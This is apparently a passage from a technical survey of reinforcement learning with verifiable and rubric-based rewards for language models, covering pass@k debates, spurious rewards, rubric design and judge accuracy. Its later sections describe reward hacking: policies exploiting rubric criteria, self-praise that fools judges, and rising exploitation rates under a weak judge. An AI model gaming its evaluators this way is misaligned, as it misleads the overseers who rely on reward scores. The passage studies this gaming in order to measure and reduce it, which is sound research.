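Because the policy learns only from its own responses, researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches new abilities or makes a model use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Here is an invented example with two problems:

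| Model | Success on A | Success on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model far better with one attempt, but no number of attempts will now solve B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran similar tests on code and on problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems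 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one response with sound reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 and did so for 23. Training on a stronger model's responses, in contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's.

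*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replies that pass@k still gives too much credit for lucky answers. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

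They also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, β the same chance for faulty reasoning, and p the share of responses with sound reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{faulty}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and p = 0.2, sound reasoning gets an average advantage of +0.97 and faulty reasoning −0.24. Training should therefore make sound reasoning more common, even though 57% of the rewarded responses in this example have faulty reasoning. But these are averages. A shortcut that gives the right answer 80% of the time would earn more than the group's mean of 0.42, so training would reinforce it too.

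The reply doesn't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results, because they found the same crossover in code, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. But Wen, Liu and colleagues cite a model that outperformed its base at up to 1,024 attempts and kept its lead on recent programming problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base when training follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems.

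Both sides agree that RLVR makes correct answers more likely on a single attempt, which is what most users need. Yue and colleagues' evidence also supports the claim that, in the runs they tested, RLVR mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find. It doesn't establish that RLVR can never add an ability, and they suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might do so.

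### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised a different doubt by replacing correct rewards with useless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500. The first version of their paper gives these gains:

| What the reward depended on | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
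| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards favour no kind of response on average, so Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the clipping rule in GRPO. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before clipping removes the incentive to go further, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. They argue that this bias towards likely tokens strengthens habits the model learned in pre-training, such as working through problems in the style of code.

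*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On newly created calculation problems, the Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random or incorrect ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that spurious rewards make Qwen models retrieve memorised answers.

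Contamination can't easily explain every effect of spurious rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they also helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of logic puzzle, which suggests that the effect depends on the match between model and task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, or how varied its outputs are.

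*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removed the problems as well as the correct rewards. Its prompts contained random tokens with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and put the final number on a marked line. After 500 steps of random rewards, an early version of the OLMo-2 model had improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on problems held out from training. The result was very different without the instruction. The researchers saw the same pattern in a Qwen and a Llama model. The prompts contained nothing to solve, so the training must have brought out behaviour that the models had already learned.

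Some of that behaviour may simply be presenting the answer properly. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of RLVR's improvement on unfamiliar subjects comes from answer format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and argue that these baselines are too low. If they are right, part of the reported gain only makes up for a poor prompt.

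The finding that random rewards can raise benchmark scores has held up, but it applies only to particular combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. On the new calculation problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, so the finding doesn't show that correct rewards are unnecessary. A developer can measure what a checker contributes by training a second policy on random rewards and testing both policies on problems newer than the model. Results from more than one model family would also help. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models larger than 32 billion parameters.

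### Why researchers turned to rubrics

Gunjal et al. and Huang et al. used rubrics to train models on tasks without a checkable answer. For the parent's question, a rubric can give separate credit for naming the warning signs, advising fluids and warning against aspirin, however the response words them. The judge can still be wrong about each criterion. In one study of medical rubrics, a weak judge accepted 10.3% of the criteria that a panel of stronger models considered unmet and rejected 6.8% of those the panel considered met. Models can also game rubrics, as they can checks. In Huang et al.'s early training runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, which raised its reward without any real improvement.

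## Writing a rubric and turning it into a reward

To train on a rubric, a developer has to choose the criteria, decide how much each counts, and pick a judge to apply them. Earlier work on safety and on medical testing had already developed most of these components.

### Principles, rules and medical criteria

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. They wrote a list of about ten principles and had a model apply them in two stages. In the first, the model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picked the better of two answers according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on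 these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then optimised the policy against it.

One aim was transparency, because a person can read ten principles but can't read tens of thousands of human comparisons and summarise what a model would learn from them. The policy was still trained with a learned reward model based on the principles, so all the weaknesses of such models remained.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model. Vague instructions had also caused problems with human annotators. When ranking replies to messages about self-harm, some had favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to users in other countries.

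Mu and colleagues replaced general principles with propositions that are either true or false of a response, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and the total reward was

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here R<sub>helpful</sub> is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and each φ is one of the grader's probabilities or a combination of several. The researchers fitted the weights w on synthetic responses whose correct ranking followed from the rules. They needed human labels for only 518 responses, and used those labels to refine the grader's prompts.

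In a human evaluation, 97.3% of responses from the policy trained with the rules contained no unsafe content, and the policy answered 97.0% of the requests it should have answered. For a policy trained on human safety labels, the figures were 100% and 84.7%. The human labels were therefore better at preventing unsafe content, but the rules scored higher on a measure that balanced the two goals, at 97.1 against 91.7, mainly because the policy trained on human labels refused so many harmless requests. A policy with no safety training scored 95.8 on that measure.

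HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has more specific criteria. It contains 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI designed it for evaluation, with a judge marking each response against the criteria for that conversation. In Bayesian terms, Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a prior over criteria, fixed before anyone has seen the prompt, and an instance-specific rubric as that prior updated on the prompt.

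### Drafting the criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* turned rubrics of this kind into a training signal. Gunjal and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The procedure is:

1. Collect prompts with reference answers. The researchers assembled about 20,000 in medicine and another 20,000 in science.
2. Give a strong language model each question and its reference answer, and ask it for 7 to 20 criteria. They used GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science.
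3. Have the same model label each criterion as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, where a Pitfall is a common mistake.
4. Convert the labels into weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.
5. During training, sample 16 responses to each prompt, have a judge grade them against the rubric and update the policy with GRPO.

Each criterion has to be self-contained, so that a judge can apply it without specialist knowledge. One question in the medical set asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The Essential criteria require the response to apply a particular formula correctly and to recommend about 150 mEq. An Important criterion requires it to explain that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first because rapid correction is risky. The judge doesn't need to know the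 right dose, because the criterion states it. But if the reference answer gives the wrong dose, the rubric will reward that dose in every response.

The finished rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum the instructions allowed. In the medical set, 31% of the criteria were Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfalls.

It is easy to give a Pitfall criterion the wrong sign. Gunjal and colleagues state that they word Pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. But they instruct the rubric-writing model to use negative weights and openings such as "Does not mention". Their two published examples are also inconsistent. The Pitfall for the bicarbonate question is true of a response that fails to mention the danger of correcting too fast, while the one for a chemistry question is true of a response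 that avoids a mistake about solubility. Both have a weight of −1, so if a developer applies the same sign to both, one of them will favour the worse response. Grading one good answer and one deliberately bad answer for a sample of prompts would expose the problem before training starts.

### From criteria to a number

If a rubric has k criteria with weights w, and c is 1 when the response meets a criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is the weight met divided by the total weight:

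$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is the special case of a rubric reward with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a c that records whether the answer matches the key. The reliability can still be very different, because a program determines c in RLVR, while a judge usually determines it in a rubric.

A rubric for the parent's question about a two-year-old with a temperature of 39 °C might look like this:

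| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Names signs that the child needs urgent help, such as trouble breathing | Essential | 1.0 |
| Says that this temperature alone is not usually a reason to go to hospital at her age | Essential | 1.0 |
| Advises offering fluids regularly | Important | 0.7 |
| Suggests ways to keep her comfortable | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | Pitfall | 0.9 |

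The weights add up to 3.9. Four responses to the prompt could then score as follows, with the advantages that GRPO would compute if they formed one group:

| Response | What it misses | Weight met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | 3.9 | 1.00 | +1.72 |
| Brief but safe | Fluids and comfort | 2.9 | 0.74 | −0.65 |
| No warning signs | One Essential | 2.9 | 0.74 | −0.65 |
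| Recommends aspirin | The Pitfall | 3.0 | 0.77 | −0.42 |

Partial credit is useful here. An all-or-nothing check would give the last three responses the same score, and it would provide no training signal on a prompt where the policy never produced a complete answer. But this rubric distributes partial credit badly. The brief answer meets both Essentials and avoids the Pitfall, but it scores the same as an answer that omits only the warning signs. The answer that recommends aspirin scores higher than both. If the group had contained only the three incomplete answers, the aspirin answer would have had an advantage of +1.41, and training would have made that advice more likely.

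Changing how the score is normalised doesn't help. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives mistakes negative weights and divides the score by the sum of the positive weights only. For the parent's question, this subtracts 0.9 from every response's total and divides by 3.0 instead of 3.9. The aspirin answer then gets 0.70 and the brief one 0.67. GRPO's normalisation cancels both the subtraction and the change of divisor, so the advantages stay the same.

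### Vetoes, curves and overall scores

The simplest fix is to change the weights. If the aspirin criterion had a weight above 3.0, every response that avoided aspirin would outscore every response that recommended it. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a training set with 20,000 rubrics has many combinations of criteria to check.

In the Rubicon system, Huang and colleagues add several rules to the weighted sum. One is a veto, which cancels the reward from all other criteria if an answer fails a critical one. With a veto on the Essentials and the Pitfall, the answer without warning signs and the one recommending aspirin would score 0, while the brief answer would keep its 0.74.

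Vetoes have two drawbacks. If every response in a group fails a criterion that carries a veto, all the rewards are zero and the partial credit is lost. A veto also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. The weak medical judge described earlier rejected 6.8% of the criteria that a response had met. If three criteria carry a veto and the errors are independent, a judge with that error rate would give a faultless response zero reward about 19% of the time. Vetoes are therefore best reserved for serious failures that a judge can recognise reliably.

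Huang and colleagues also use saturation, which gives diminishing returns for improvement on a single criterion. If a judge grades warmth from 1 to 5, a rise from 1 to 3 could add more reward than a rise from 3 to 5. The policy then gains more by correcting a weakness than by perfecting a strength. Other rules let criteria interact, so that naming a warning sign might count in full only if the response also tells the parent what to do about it.

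The last of their rules stretches the differences between high scores, which may otherwise bunch together. Under GRPO, this changes the advantages only in groups with at least three different scores. With just two, the advantages depend on how many responses got each score, not on how far apart the scores are.

Gunjal and colleagues tried a different solution, which they call implicit aggregation. The judge sees the response, all the criteria and their labels, and gives one overall score from 1 to 10. If the judge has learned that aspirin is dangerous for children, it can give that answer the lowest score without a special rule. But the developer can't see which criteria lowered the score, and some responses will tie because there are sixteen of them and only ten possible scores.

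In their experiments, implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. They call the fixed weighted sum more interpretable but potentially brittle, and leave the choice to the developer. For a safety-critical task, a developer could have the judge both mark each criterion and give an overall score, then inspect the responses where the two differ most.

### Results in medicine

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric reward raised the result on HealthBench by up to 31% in relative terms, and on the GPQA-Diamond science questions by 7%, compared with training on a 1-to-10 score given without a rubric. They also tested a fixed rubric with four general criteria: the response should be correct, complete, concise and useful. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, which they think is because it missed the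 particular requirements and common mistakes of each question.

For a closer comparison, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. This let them use the clinicians' own rubrics as one of the rewards.

| Training signal | Score on 1,000 held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's bare score | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
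| Generated rubrics, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Generated rubrics, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written from a reference answer beat the bare score by 12 points. Showing the judge the reference answer without a rubric accounted for nearly 8 of those points, so much of the improvement may come from the information in the reference. Turning the reference into explicit criteria added another 4.2 points.

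The paper claims that even the weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" scoring against a reference answer, but the difference between 32.0 and 31.7 doesn't support this. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8, and differences between training runs add more uncertainty. Another experiment in the paper, also with o3-mini rubrics written from reference answers, scored 37.2%, compared with 35.9% in the table. The 1.1-point gap between generated and human-written rubrics is therefore too small to rank them.

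Changing the rubric's design affected the score less than one might expect. Using only the Essential criteria lowered it from 37.2% to 34.9%, which suggests that the other criteria are useful. Removing the Pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this is because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes another model will make, though inconsistent wording of the Pitfalls may also have contributed. Removing the labels raised the score to 38.8%. A developer probably gains more from good criteria than from finely tuned weights.

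The HealthBench scores may overstate the benefit of rubric training. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the trained policies. A policy could therefore have raised its score by learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to reward, without giving better answers. The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller but more independent, because those questions are multiple-choice and have answer keys.

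### Training for style and emotional tone

Huang and colleagues applied rubrics to creative writing and emotional conversation, where even a reference answer is of limited use. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics from people, language models, and the two working together. Some covered a single prompt, and others a whole task or dataset.

One of their rubrics describes a plain narrative style. The judge scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5, looking for qualities such as understated emotion, short sentences and concrete detail. Chen and colleagues call a rubric with separately graded dimensions analytic, and one of yes-or-no items atomic. An analytic rubric suits style, which is hard to reduce to yes-or-no items, but it leaves more to the judge's discretion.

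Rubicon started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, and used only about 5,000 training samples. The team first trained on instructions with strict constraints and then on creative and social tasks, because training on both together often lowered overall performance. They also dropped prompts on which the starting model scored very high or very low.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
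|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.82 | 81.89 | +4.07 |
| WritingBench | 75.65 | 80.11 | +4.46 |
| Judgemark v2 (grading other models' writing) | 56.20 | 69.20 | +13.00 |
| EQ-Bench3 (emotional intelligence) | 73.35 | 79.55 | +6.20 |
| IFEval | 83.55 | 81.70 | −1.85 |
| Collie (constraints) | 35.77 | 40.27 | +4.50 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.68 | 60.79 | +6.11 |
| Average | 65.29 | 70.50 | +5.21 |

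The average exceeded the 68.08 scored by DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Judgemark accounts for more than a third of the gain. Without it, the average rises by 3.9 points, and the lead over DeepSeek-V3 shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.5. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose by 4.1 points, although the rubrics weren't designed for mathematics.

The drop on IFEval is small, but IFEval tests constraints that a program can check, and the first training stage had concentrated on constraints. The drop is a reason to keep using automatic checks while training on open-ended tasks. The before-and-after scores reflect the whole training process, including the choice of prompts and the two stages, so they don't isolate the rubrics' contribution.

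Huang and colleagues found that a single rubric was easy to exploit, and that adding many rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains. They tested each set of rubrics separately before including it in the main training.

### Checklists for everyday requests

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, wrote rubrics for ordinary user requests. They generated a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. These instructions have no reference answers, so the researchers needed another source of detail for the checklists.

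The researchers had four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer each instruction, to get responses of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter model read the responses, listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. When the researchers compared checklists by hand on 50 instructions, they preferred these 56% of the time and those written from the instruction alone 38% of the time. A model trained with the checklists based on sample responses scored 75.3% on FollowBench, against 72.8% for one trained with checklists based on the instruction alone. FollowBench tests requests with up to five constraints, and this score is the share of requests for which a response meets all of them.

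The judge scored the response on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. Language models are poor at exact counting, so for an item such as "Does the text contain 3 commas?" they also ran a small program and averaged its result with the judge's score. The response's final score was the weighted average over all items.

The researchers used this score to build preference pairs, not directly as a reward for reinforcement learning. They sampled two responses to each instruction, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained the model with DPO to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. For comparison, they also chose pairs with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

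| How the preferred response was chosen | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5% | 78.1% | 71.4% | 51.3% | 33.5% |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 82.0% | 69.5% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2% | 83.5% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 37.6% |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 51.0% | 28.8% |
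| Judge with a checklist | 72.6% | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 36.2% |

The paper's title is right for the first three benchmarks, which test whether a response follows detailed constraints. The Skywork reward model did better on the last two, which measure preferences on general requests. It led by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, or 4.4 after a correction for length. The checklist's gain on IFEval was 0.1 points under strict marking and 2.3 points under marking that allowed small formatting differences.

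The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative about rubrics, because the same judge graded the responses in both. Adding the checklist improved the trained policy on all five benchmarks. Part of the improvement came from the programs, but even without them the FollowBench score was 73.8%, compared with 70.3% for the judge without a checklist. The largest benefit on FollowBench was for constraints on content, such as asking for an economic forecast that also takes inflation into account. A judge giving one overall score can easily overlook the added requirement about inflation.

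Checklist scores predicted human preferences less accurately than the two reward models did. On the difficult conversations in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the checklist picked the preferred response 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Skywork. Yet models trained with checklist scores followed constraints better than those trained with the reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works in training.

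DPO was also not a hard test of the checklist. All the pairs came from the starting model, so the policy couldn't keep producing new responses until it found ones that the judge overrated.

### Who should write the criteria

Human-written and generated rubrics did about equally well in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment. Rezaei and colleagues found a clearer advantage for human-written rubrics. They had human annotators write rubrics for 1,500 general prompts and experts write them for 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The expert rubrics averaged 18 criteria. The researchers then used o3-mini to generate rubrics for the same prompts and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set.

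| Measure | Generated rubrics | Human-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, general prompts | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Win rate over starting model, general prompts | 52.8% | 62.2% |
| AlpacaEval | 39.5% | 46.4% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2% | 28.0% |
| Arena-Hard | 51.5% | 52.4% |
| Rubric score, expert prompts | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Win rate over starting model, expert prompts | 46.4% | 51.8% |
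| GPQA-Diamond | 36.6% | 36.2% |
| GSM8K | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Human-written rubrics did better on seven of the nine measures, but some of the leads are weaker than they look. The 6.9-point lead on AlpacaEval disappears after correcting for length, so the human-written rubrics may mainly have encouraged longer answers there. The two rubric scores come from test rubrics that people wrote under the same guidelines, which should favour policies trained on human-written rubrics.

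The reference answers may explain the difference from the medical result. Gunjal and colleagues' best generated rubrics drew on them, but the instructions that Rezaei and colleagues gave o3-mini included only the question. The closest equivalent in the medical experiment is the rubrics generated without a reference, which scored 2.8 points below the human-written ones, similar to the gaps of 2.2 and 2.1 points in the rubric scores above. If so, a language model can turn a good answer into criteria about as well as an expert can, but is worse at working out from the question alone what a good answer needs.

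A more capable model can make up some of the shortfall from writing rubrics without reference answers. When Gunjal and colleagues generated medical rubrics this way, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for those from o3-mini. Giving o3-mini the reference answers raised its result to 35.9%, so the references helped more than switching to GPT-4o. Larger models did not always write better rubrics. Those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, slightly above the 31.1% for those from a 32-billion-parameter one.

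Experts may also be better at anticipating mistakes. In Rezaei and colleagues' data, one chemistry task is to find a way to make a particular ring-shaped molecule from glyoxal. The expert's rubric deducts 10 points for proposing a geometrically impossible structure and 5 for each of several plausible but wrong reactions. The instructions for generating rubrics with o3-mini allowed only positive weights, from 1 to 10, so its rubrics could not directly penalise such errors.

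If a developer has good reference answers but a limited budget, the best approach is probably to generate the rubrics and have experts correct a sample. Without reference answers, experts' time is better spent writing either the answers or the criteria for the prompts where mistakes would do the most harm.

### Choosing a judge

A person or a strong model writes each rubric once, but the judge must apply it to every response. With 20,000 prompts, 16 responses each and 7.5 criteria per rubric, one pass requires about 2.4 million verdicts. If the judge marks all the criteria for a response together, as Rezaei and colleagues do, this takes 320,000 calls. Collecting more scores per item adds to the computing time. Viswanathan and colleagues needed 40 hours on eight H100 GPUs to collect five scores per item, and 92 hours to collect 25. Five were enough for IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on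 FollowBench became less consistent.

The cheapest judge may be too inaccurate. Mu and colleagues checked four sizes of grader on their true-or-false propositions:

| Grader | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% |
| Small | 68.1% |
| Medium | 74.8% |
| Large | 93.6% |

Policies trained with smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger ones, but they refused more harmless requests. The grader therefore still needs to be capable, even when the judgment is broken into simple propositions.

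Rezaei and colleagues compared judges by accuracy and price. They had people mark two to six responses to each of 1,000 prompts, half general and half expert, on each criterion. They then measured how well each judge agreed with these marks, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect verdicts. The judges averaged 0.811 on general prompts and 0.768 on expert ones. The same models offered the best accuracy for their price on both kinds of prompt, and they chose one of these, GPT-4.1-mini.

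For yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is the average of the judge's accuracy on criteria that are met and its accuracy on those that aren't, so J, the measure used earlier for checkers, equals 2 × AUC − 1. The averages correspond to a J of 0.62 on general prompts and 0.54 on expert ones, so meeting a criterion raises its expected contribution to the reward by only a little over half as much as it would with a perfect judge. Systematic errors are worse, because a judge that always misreads the same kind of statement will misgrade every response that contains it.

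Rubrics seem to help weak judges most. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 expert-approved answers from HealthBench, had o3 write a worse version of each, and asked judges of different sizes to score both. With a rubric, judges of every size more often scored the better answer higher, and the smaller judges improved most. The test suits rubrics because o3 made many answers worse by removing warnings or specific details, and a checklist makes such omissions easy to catch.

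They also trained a policy with each of four judges:

| Judge used in training | Bare score | With rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 points |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 points |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 points |

The smallest judge gained most, but the next smallest gained almost nothing, so the evidence from training that rubrics help smaller judges more rests largely on one model. The pattern is still plausible. Without a rubric, a judge must have learned how doctors treat acidosis to score the bicarbonate answer well, but with one it only has to find a recommendation of about 150 mEq in the text, which a small model can often do. A large model is more likely to have learned the dose already, so the criterion helps it less.

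The benefit should therefore be largest for criteria that contain the fact to look for, and smallest for those such as "explains the risks clearly", which require the judge to know the risks. Before training, a developer can have people check a few hundred of the judge's verdicts and compare its accuracy on each type of criterion. If the judge often gets a criterion wrong, the policy may learn to exploit those errors, so the criterion needs more specific wording, a stronger judge, or a program to check it instead.

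## How a model satisfies a fixed rubric without answering better

A response can sometimes earn credit by praising itself. Suppose one criterion for the parent's question about a feverish two-year-old is that the response gives relevant advice. If a response opens with "The following advice is the most relevant", a careless judge may mark the criterion as met whatever advice follows. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by He and colleagues in which models learned to fool the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

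For Rubicon, Huang and colleagues looked through early training runs for responses with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the recurring exploits into categories and wrote an extra rubric to detect them. They applied it in every later stage of training. In their framework, failing such a check can trigger a veto. They report that training became more stable and could run for longer, but they give no figures. A rubric written this way also covers only exploits that someone has noticed.

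Self-praise works because the judge makes a mistake. A policy can also raise its score with a worse answer even when the judge applies every criterion correctly, if no criterion covers the answer's fault. A more accurate judge makes fewer grading mistakes but still can't deduct marks for a fault the rubric leaves out.

### How often new credit is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of generated rubrics. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

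Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. The error rates of 10.3% and 6.8% given earlier for a weak medical judge come from this comparison. They are shares of all criteria, since they add up to 100% with the 82.9%. If a response meets 30% of its criteria, the judge wrongly accepts about 15% of the unmet ones and wrongly rejects about 23% of the met ones. These higher rates also make vetoes riskier than the earlier calculation suggested.

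To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues tested it on 300 prompts every 25 steps and looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

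Suppose the training judge newly credits a response to the parent for naming warning signs (weight 1.0), advising fluids (0.7) and suggesting ways to keep the child comfortable (0.3). All three panel judges reject the credit for warning signs, two reject the credit for fluids, and none rejects the credit for comfort. Only credits that all three reject count as exploitation, so the exploitation rate is 1.0/2.0, or 50%. This measure is conservative because it excludes the credit for fluids, even though two of the three judges rejected it.

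| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the new credit the weak judge gave late in training was wrong in both domains. Larger policies had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

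The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy has learned no new way to exploit the judge. The rate compares only consecutive tests, so a criterion that the judge credits by chance, drops and credits again counts as new each time. Once real progress slows, these chance credits make up more of the new credit. But the total scores in the weak medical run also diverged. The training judge's score kept rising, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy still scored higher than the original model on the panel's rubric score, so training with the weak judge had produced some real improvement before the gains became illusory.

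The pattern was similar on HealthBench. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper says this policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from the reported scores is 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and finished at 31.6%.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared every judge's grades with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy measures for passes and fails. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored just over 80, so it was about as close to the experts as the panel's members were. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. When all three panel judges reject something that GPT-OSS-120B accepted, the panel may sometimes be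 wrong. The experts graded other models' responses against other rubrics, so we can't tell from this comparison how often that happened in training.

### Three mistakes that judges repeat

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each one, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Nearly all fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented for the parent's question.

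| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
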